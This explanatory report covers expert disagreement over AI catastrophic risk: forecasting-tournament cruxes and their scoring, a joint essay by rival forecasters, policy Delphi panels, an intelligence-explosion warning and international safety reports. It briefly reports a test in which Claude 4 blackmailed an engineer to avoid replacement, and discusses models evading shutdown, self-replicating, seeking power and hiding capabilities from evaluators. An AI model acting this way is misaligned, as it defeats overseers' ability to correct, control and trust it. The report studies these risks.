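Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked on such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave more complicated answers. Rosenberg and colleagues write that their participants started with very different assumptions and that discussion alone gave them little new evidence about the future.

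### How to score a crux

The project used "value of information" to mean how much an answer is expected to change a forecast, rather than how much it would improve a decision, as in the earlier example about waiting. Let u be a person's probability of existential catastrophe, c their probability that the crux event happens, u₁ their probability of catastrophe if the crux event happens, and u₀ their probability of catastrophe if it doesn't. These are consistent only if u = c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀, so the organizers asked for u, c and u₁ and calculated u₀.

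They measured the change from an old estimate q to a new estimate p with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how much a forecaster's logarithmic score should improve by switching from q to p, if p is right. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The value of information is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities:

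Value of information = c × K(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × K(u₀, u)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a package of the project's data and code, includes forecasts from a skeptic with the alias Eve. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of the AI-enabled cyberattacks described in one question at 15%. Her risk estimate would have stayed at 3% if the attacks happened, so the question had no value to her as an indicator of that risk.

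Suppose instead that the attacks would raise her estimate to 10%. If they didn't happen, her estimate would have to fall to (0.03 − 0.15 × 0.10)/0.85, or about 1.8%. With logarithms to base 10, the rise scores 0.0230 and the fall 0.0013, so the value of information is 0.15 × 0.0230 + 0.85 × 0.0013, or about 0.0046. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.0585, so this crux would give her about 8% of the maximum.

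A logarithmic scale shows changes at very low probabilities, such as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, that would otherwise look trivial. But skeptics can't expect their estimates to change much on any scale. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%.

A second measure, the **value of discrimination**, shows whether an answer should bring two people closer together. Their disagreement is D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a), where a and b are their estimates of catastrophe. Using the same subscripts as before:

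Value of discrimination = D(a, b) − [c × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − c) × D(a₀, b₀)]

The two people usually also disagree about how likely c is, so the formula uses a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative result means they should disagree more.

### Why the best question closes only 5% of the gap

One of the best questions for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. This question, counted together with a ten-minute version of it, reduced disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next-best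 question did so for only seven.

The pair with the median result were Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

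Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes the compromise 22.2%. Using that probability, the expected disagreement score is 0.466, about 5% lower than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a reduction of 1.2 percentage points from the original gap of 22.7. Averaging the percentage-point gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0.

Even this small reduction depends on the compromise probability. Yael's two possible estimates average out to her current one when weighted by her own probability of the finding, and the expected gap then stays at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because the compromise probability is lower than hers. If evaluators did find dangerous capabilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, so they would end up further apart.

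The answer was expected to reduce disagreement more in other pairs. Riley, who was concerned, gave the finding a 55% chance, while the skeptic Flint gave it 1%. Learning the answer was expected to remove 23% of their disagreement, mainly because Riley would become less worried if there were no such finding. Answers to several questions might together remove more, but the organizers didn't ask participants how they would respond to combinations of events.

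### What each side wanted to know

The table shows median answers to some of the questions. Each number is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't have to be consistent with one another.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, skeptics | Concerned estimate of catastrophe: if yes, if no | Skeptical estimate of catastrophe: if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% |
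| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters see at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
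| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people who reasoned like them would change their minds. One question concerned named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If most of these researchers became much less worried, so would the concerned group, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their forecasts. For the median pair, this question was expected to increase disagreement by about 10%.

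Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would see their peers changing their minds as a sign that persuasive evidence had appeared, and were not simply planning to copy them. If so, each group expected the other's experts to change their minds for bad reasons.

The two groups' other priorities also differed. The concerned group cared most about alignment, and a solution that worked in theory would have lowered its median to 2% but left the skeptics' median unchanged. The skeptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies were advancing and whether AI systems had sought power in practice. Their median would have risen to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but they gave this only a 0.25% chance.

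Some popular subjects barely affected participants' estimates of catastrophic risk. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate in response to faster American economic growth or a federal testing requirement. Participants may still have thought testing was useful. A government might require tests because AI had become more dangerous, and that danger could offset the risk reduction they expected from testing.

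Participants sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same hypothetical event. One such event was the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a median probability of 43%, and the skeptics 2%. If it happened, ten participants would be more worried about AI, eight less worried and four unaffected. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean dangerous AI was close.

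### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the dispute: poor engagement, different expectations about the next few years, different expectations about the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The cruxes they found were weak, which is evidence that short-term expectations don't explain most of the dispute, although better questions might reveal stronger cruxes.

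To test whether participants understood each other, the organizers asked them for the three best arguments on each side. The answers largely matched. The concerned group could explain the skeptics' view that extinction requires many unlikely steps and that killing everyone is hard. The skeptics could explain the concerned group's fears that AI is progressing fast, that alignment is difficult and that competition makes companies careless. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

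The skeptics' account of the concerned group's position left out an important argument, that survival requires many things to go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out this omission and noted that the concerned group had put the argument first in its own list. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarize it. They describe the evidence against poor engagement as "moderate" in one part of their report and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems closer to what they found.

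### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups gave much closer estimates when they considered a wider range of harms over a longer period. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or push average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When the harm occurs | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
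| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group's forecasts imply a 40% chance of severe harm over the whole period, and the skeptics' forecasts imply 30%. The two groups also nearly agreed about how capable AI would become. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the skeptics 90%, that AI would surpass human cognitive abilities in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

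The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". In interviews and written comments, skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. Skeptics also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

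The agreement at 30% and 40% is less significant than it appears, because nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the next thousand years. The two forecasts also combine outcomes on which the groups disagreed sharply. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the skeptics gave 0.02%.

The skeptics' 7.6% estimate for severe harm before 2100 is more useful for policy than their estimate for existential catastrophe. It is about 60 times as high and well above the 1% threshold in the earlier worked example. But that threshold depends on the size of the loss. If these wider harms were only a tenth as bad as the loss in the example, the threshold would rise to 10%, and the skeptics' estimate would again fall below it.

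At least some of the skeptics didn't think their low estimates were a reason to wait. One wrote that policymakers should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Another called 1% "a high risk". These comments show that someone can be a skeptic in this dispute and still want governments to act, though they don't show that either skeptic would have supported any particular law.

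### What counts as evidence

The groups also started from different assumptions. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of predicted events rarely unfold as expected. The concerned group looked to the species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was more extraordinary, that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

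This difference was clearest in their arguments about instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown. The concerned group thought even a system with limited goals could do this, and that a system trained to pursue a safe goal might pursue a dangerous one in unfamiliar conditions. The skeptics replied that only a small share of possible goals require killing people, that deception and violence have serious drawbacks as strategies, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values. They accepted that the theory showed a danger was possible, but wanted real examples before calling it likely.

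Readers of the institute's summary argued about who had the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because it was predicting a break with the past, while skeptics could point to the historical record. Another answered that this didn't make long arguments more reliable, and that an argument probably isn't strong enough if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records.

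But the tournament gave some reason to doubt that a good record on other subjects carries over to AI. The skeptics were making predictions too, for example that society would respond in time to early signs of danger.

A third reader objected to calling this a difference in worldview, because the concerned group might trust multistep arguments only when the subject is AI. Rosenberg and colleagues want to find out whether the same pattern appears in other debates. Their worldview explanation fits what participants said but has been largely untested so far.

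### How far to trust the results

With only 11 people in each group, a few unusual answers could change the ranking of the cruxes. To check this, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. A few of the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. The skeptics' top question, about superforecasters changing their minds, ranked above any other given question in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance.

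Resampling can't show what people from another community would have said. The organizers found the concerned participants mainly through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, and nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters. AI researchers who dismiss the danger, as Yann LeCun does, could have given different reasons for their skepticism. The participants weren't representative, though the organizers had good reasons for their design. They looked for people who could present the concerned case well because critics had complained that the tournament lacked them. They also kept the groups small so that participants could engage deeply.

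Some questions were also loosely worded. The one about dangerous capabilities didn't specify how hard the system had to be to shut down. Keeping copies running on ordinary rented computers would be much easier than breaking into secure data centers. One skeptic wasn't worried by a positive finding because a system might have the capabilities "only barely" and never use them. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people who expect AI to be dangerous may imagine a more alarming version of the same event, and that better wording would only partly solve this problem.

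Some answers changed a lot when participants had more time. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters of increasing size was 37% in ten-minute forecasts, but 17% when participants spent about an hour on the question. In the shorter exercise, the median skeptic gave a 15% chance that the United States would implement at least four of 12 listed AI policies, but in the longer one gave a 50% chance that it would implement at least five.

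Participants may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned forecasters often expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because government attention had increased. The 5% result therefore describes how people expected to react, and their actual reactions could be larger or smaller. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the version published in the journal Risk Analysis, has a subtitle about the "limits" of adversarial collaboration.

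### What evidence since 2023 could change

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on several of the cruxes. The test in which Claude 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid replacement is relevant to the question about dangerous capabilities but doesn't answer it, because a positive answer also requires evidence that a model can replicate itself and acquire resources, in real conditions or a close simulation.

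A related question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it sought power by manipulating people, hacking or spreading copies of itself. An unauthorized cyberattack by an AI system would not be enough on its own, because the developer would also have to try to disable the system. Even if both happened, the median skeptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 0.20%, compared with 0.12% otherwise.

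The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models' growing ability to distinguish tests from real use. This ability also complicates the question about dangerous capabilities. Much of the expected agreement depended on concerned participants becoming less worried if evaluators found no such capabilities by 2030, but that result would be less reassuring if models could hide what they can do.

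Rapid AI progress in mathematics would do little to settle the dispute. Even if AI solved one of the famous problems on the organizers' list, the median skeptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 0.12%. The policy questions asked about the federal government, so the laws that California and New York passed in 2025 don't meet their conditions.

The question about superforecasters changing their minds requires a new survey of the tournament's participants in 2030, so results from other panels can't resolve it. The 0.12% and 20% medians date from May 2023, before most of this evidence existed, so officials shouldn't treat them as the participants' current views.

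## Joint statements and public debates between opponents

The organizers of the adversarial collaboration looked for events that would change people's forecasts and found few. Other opponents have instead looked for predictions and policies they already agree on. This is easier, and the results may be more useful to legislators, who can pass a rule without settling on a probability.

### What the authors of two rival accounts agree on

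In April 2025, two groups published opposing accounts of where AI is heading. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence, and the Princeton skeptics Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In November, three of the forecasters published a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

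The forecasters expect AI to transform the world radically within about ten years. They think progress will speed up sharply once AI systems can automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, as with electricity and the internet. They think people and institutions take a long time to put a technology to use, and that more capable AI won't remove most of the obstacles.

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Carlini, Kapoor and one of the forecasters tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they failed, much as the participants in the adversarial collaboration had. If both sides expect much the same from the next few years, it may not be possible to tell from what happens in that time which side is right.

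Many of the shared positions depend on the term "strong AGI", defined as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It works mostly as a tool and spreads gradually | When strong AGI will arrive: the forecasters' median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon |
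| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be a normal technology | Whether developers could build it without slow feedback from real-world use |
| Benchmarks | AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years | How much the scores reveal about useful work |
| Reliability | AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years or much later |
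| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and it should not be the only defense | Whether other controls would work on superhuman systems |
| Critical systems | Current AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions | Little at present, though the forecasters might accept it for future systems that developers had rigorously shown to be safe |
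| Oversight | Developers should have to disclose safety measures, independent auditors should test models, and governments should build expertise | No dispute listed |
| Use across the economy | It is generally good | No dispute listed |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would make progress rapid |

### How the shared predictions have held up

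Some of these predictions are compatible with almost any outcome, which must have made it easier for both sides to sign. The signatories "believe it is possible" that AI will saturate a long list of benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

The prediction that AI would saturate benchmarks, possibly even ARC-AGI-3, is coming true early. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% under its standard setup. The same model scored 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI designed. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this result without changing their view, because they never thought a high score would mean AI could do the corresponding job.

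The claim that AI will mostly work as a tool, unable to operate on its own for long, has held up less well. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). OpenAI said in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither report shows a dramatic speedup in total progress, which the authors didn't expect before strong AGI.

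All the authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many had proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the others might contain errors. The manuscripts may already refute the prediction, depending on whether mathematics counts as science and how much people directed the work.

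Even a clear failure of the shared predictions might not strengthen either side's case. In a guide to their thesis, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they predict slow effects on society even if capabilities advance quickly. They do, however, accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin recursive self-improvement, a continuing cycle in which they improve themselves. The companies' reports about automated research are therefore more relevant to the dispute than any benchmark score, though automating part of the research does not complete the cycle.

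### Why a middle position is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can simply take a middle position between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They describe each as a worldview, in which assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of reading evidence support one another. Someone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. They also think that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong.

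The forecasters behind *AI 2027* often ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027. When the two answer that it will look much like 2025, the forecasters ask about 2035 or 2045 and regard the lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already expect a sudden transformation.

Another example concerns the limits of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had missed their point by comparing AI with the unaided brain. They count tools, including AI, as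 part of human ability, so they compare AI with trained teams using simple software.

Evidence doesn't easily resolve a dispute like this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but they could reply that the study didn't test it, because giving money to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

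They may exaggerate how hard it is to combine the two views. They say in the same guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a person can consistently accept one set and reject the other. A reader could agree that businesses will adopt AI slowly but doubt that people can control a highly capable system inside the company that built it. This middle position may be common among people who worry about AI but don't expect rapid economic change.

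Narayanan and Kapoor consider agreement on policy more important than agreement in beliefs. They expect even "easy" measures to be very hard to implement, and say that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical measures sought by people worried about superintelligence. They have also held eight to ten moderated conversations with critics in a year, which they found more productive than exchanging essays.

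### Common ground proposed by outsiders

Think tanks have tried to describe common ground on behalf of the opposing camps. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two interdependent things to benefit from AI: a way for people and AI to coexist that leaves people with meaningful control over their lives, and an international security system stable enough to let people build that coexistence.

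Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper for a Fudan University research center, was most struck by its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they lose the capacity for self-determination. This shared interest could give the rival governments a reason to talk even if neither trusts the other.

Hardly anyone opposes human control or international stability. People can cite national security to argue for developing AI faster, or human control to argue for slowing down. The paper may give the two sides a shared vocabulary, but they could agree on control and stability and still vote differently on every AI bill. Unlike the joint essay, it also doesn't commit any named opponents to a position.

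Two other projects have looked for measures that make sense whoever is right. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a discussion of "no-regrets" actions that included Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and experts from several institutions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. They take no position on whether to slow AI development, one of the most divisive questions in the debate.

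### Two expert panels with different advice

When experts rate specific policies, they agree on much less. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures meant to make an AI-caused catastrophe less likely. They considered most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end they were more skeptical that most were feasible.

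The two most promising categories were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may depend on states, companies and other groups outside the federal government. They suggest disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

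A low feasibility rating is partly a political forecast, and it doesn't mean a measure would fail if a government adopted it. If legislators drop audits because experts call them infeasible, the experts will have helped make their own forecast come true. The study took place as a new administration was taking office in Washington, which may explain some of the pessimism. Still, the panel anticipated part of what happened later in 2025, when California and New York passed laws that required disclosure but not the outside audits in earlier drafts.

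In an MIT-led Delphi study, 272 experts assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governance actors such as governments and regulators. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. MIT concludes from this that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down to invest in safety falls behind its competitors.

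The two panels may disagree less than this advice suggests. The MIT-led participants rated how severe the risks were, who was exposed and who should respond, while RAND's experts judged policies. Someone could believe both that governments should regulate AI developers and that the US government won't. Saeri and colleagues note that the Delphi method can remove disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions, but these two panels answered different questions. An official could cite either study as the view of experts.

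### The September 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion

Twenty-two researchers published a paper on September 28, 2026, about what could happen if AI systems took over AI research. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, they included Hinton, Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta vice president Dawn Song. InfoCom also lists Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and says the company staff signed in a personal capacity.

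The authors fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems would help build better successors, which would speed up the next round of research. Because developers can copy these systems and run the copies at the same time, fully automating this research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now work on the most advanced models.

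They see three main dangers. New capabilities could arrive faster than society can adapt, leading to AI-assisted pandemics, attacks on infrastructure or widespread job losses. People could permanently lose control of powerful systems. A company or country could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, and the mere prospect of this could start an international conflict.

The text doesn't claim that any of this is certain. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) summarizes its position as being that automating AI research "could trigger" an intelligence explosion. InfoCom reports that the text lists limits on computing hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns from research as possible obstacles. It describes an explosion driven by software as possible, based on preliminary evidence. But it firmly recommends that governments prepare beforehand, since there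 may be no time to act once an explosion begins. People who think an explosion is nearly inevitable and those who think it is merely possible could both sign such a text.

The proposed measures go well beyond those in the joint essay. They include auditors inside the leading companies and mandatory reports on how much research AI performs, how fast it is progressing and where AI makes high-stakes research decisions. They also include safety requirements, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and monitoring of risky experiments, with the power to stop them.

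This paper did not bring opponents together as the joint essay did, so it is weak evidence that people who once dismissed the danger have changed their minds. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Hinton and Bengio had already warned that self-improving AI could threaten humanity's existence. In May 2026, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave a probability of at least 60% that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

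In 2025, however, Hinton had endorsed New York's RAISE Act, while Clark had criticized it. The September paper, which both coauthored, supports mandatory reporting and outside oversight. Clark may have changed his position, or he may find it easier to support a proposal that has no statutory wording, penalties or definition of which companies it covers. His response to an actual bill would show which is true.

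### What happened in front of an audience

Debates and talks can reach people who haven't yet taken a side. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* tested this at Harvard in March 2026, though the event was not a debate between opponents. Nate Soares, coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study.

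About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after it. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

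| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less changed their estimates more, but those who had heard a great deal also became slightly more worried, a statistically significant change. Only the self-described experts showed no increase. Just two of the ten changed their answers, too few to show that experts became less worried.

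The four groups gave similar estimates before the talk, but afterward people with less prior knowledge tended to give higher estimates than those with more. The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%.

Kestin and Soares can't rule out that people gave higher estimates because they felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the surveys were anonymous. They also had no comparison group and didn't report whether the changes lasted. A talk by a skeptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. If legislators new to the subject respond as this audience did, their estimates could depend heavily on which expert they hear first.

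### How much the agreement is worth

The joint essay, RAND's panel and the September paper all deal with specific measures, so their positions can be compared directly.

| Measure | Joint essay | RAND's panel | September 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Should be a requirement | Incentives to disclose risks are among the two most promising options | Mandatory reports on automated research |
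| Outside auditors | Should test models regularly | Mandatory audits are among the least promising options | Should work inside companies |
| Safety standards | None proposed | Voluntary ones are promising, mandatory ones are not | Specific requirements |
| Government limits on development | None proposed | Restrictions on particular actors are among the least promising options | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

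Only disclosure has support in all three, though the RAND experts preferred incentives to the legal duties that the others want. Disclosure imposes a small enough burden for both camps to support it. But California enacted a disclosure law before the joint essay or RAND's results came out, so neither publication can explain why legislators chose that approach.

The joint essay was written to find points of agreement, so the length of its list is weak evidence of how much the two sides agree overall. It leaves out liability, bans on releasing risky models and restrictions on openly released ones. The first two were central to the fight over SB 1047, and Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against the third. The two sides would probably have found it harder to sign an essay that covered those subjects.

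The essay also gives no sign that either side persuaded the other about the long term. Between April and November 2025, the three forecasters moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, but they attributed the change to events and a better forecasting model.

One reader thanked the authors for "removing ammunition" from people who treat disagreement as a reason to abandon caution. The essay does so in debates over disclosure and government expertise, where opponents can no longer claim that only people who expect superintelligence want such measures. Opponents of a liability rule or a limit on AI development can still cite the dispute, and can add that the two sides proposed neither when they worked together.

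## International scientific reports on AI

The joint essay by skeptics and forecasters represented the views of only the few people who signed it. Governments have asked much larger groups of experts for consensus-style reports, which set out what is known, what is uncertain and where the experts differ. The International AI Safety Report has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, and a United Nations (UN) panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. An official who doesn't know which experts to believe could turn to these reports, provided the experts agreed on something definite.

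### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments commissioned the report at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Six months later, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings from 75 experts. The first full edition had 96 contributors and the second more than 100. Yoshua Bengio chaired all three. The British government's AI institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute where Bengio works, provided the secretariat.

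Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second edition. Each participating government or international body nominated one person to an advisory panel, while a separate team of more than 30 people wrote the text. Specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and to outside organizations, including 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to use. The advisory panel could give only technical feedback, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report.

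No government could therefore strike out a sentence it disliked, as governments can in the main summaries of IPCC climate reports, which they approve line by line. Bengio's procedure protects the writers from political bargaining, but a government that never approved the text can more easily ignore it.

The contributors have also changed how they record dissent. Bengio's interim report had a page headed "Differing views" near the end, but the contents of the two full editions list no such page. In the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as in the interim one, the experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In 2026 they wrote only that contributors "differ on some points". They may disagree less than before, but the milder wording is weak evidence of this, because the group of contributors had partly changed and neither sentence includes a count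 of the disagreements.

In the chapters, the writers describe disputes with phrases such as "some experts" and "others", so readers can tell that a dispute exists but usually not how many people are on each side. A disclaimer says that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Nobody is on record as accepting any particular sentence, whereas Narayanan and the *AI 2027* forecasters put their names to every point in their joint essay.

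### The UN panel and the American vote against it

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It appointed the 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States opposed. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), and two of them are American. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

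*The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (UN Innovation Network) describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the report's text. Their job is to document consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. The General Assembly barred them from considering military uses of AI. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, and the panel plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects before and after it.

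In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members call their findings a "broad consensus" and expect no member to endorse every point. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". As with the Safety Report, readers can't tell who disagreed about what.

The American vote against the panel matters more than the tally suggests, because the panel is supposed to advise the US government, which has a lot of influence over AI developers. By the panel's figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and American institutions produced 59 of that year's 107 notable models.

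The United States also dropped out of the Safety Report. Thirty countries nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, and the American adviser was an official at the Department of Commerce. The other 29 countries nominated advisers again for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the United States, where a new administration had taken office, did not. American companies and academics still contributed.

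### How the experts word disputed risks

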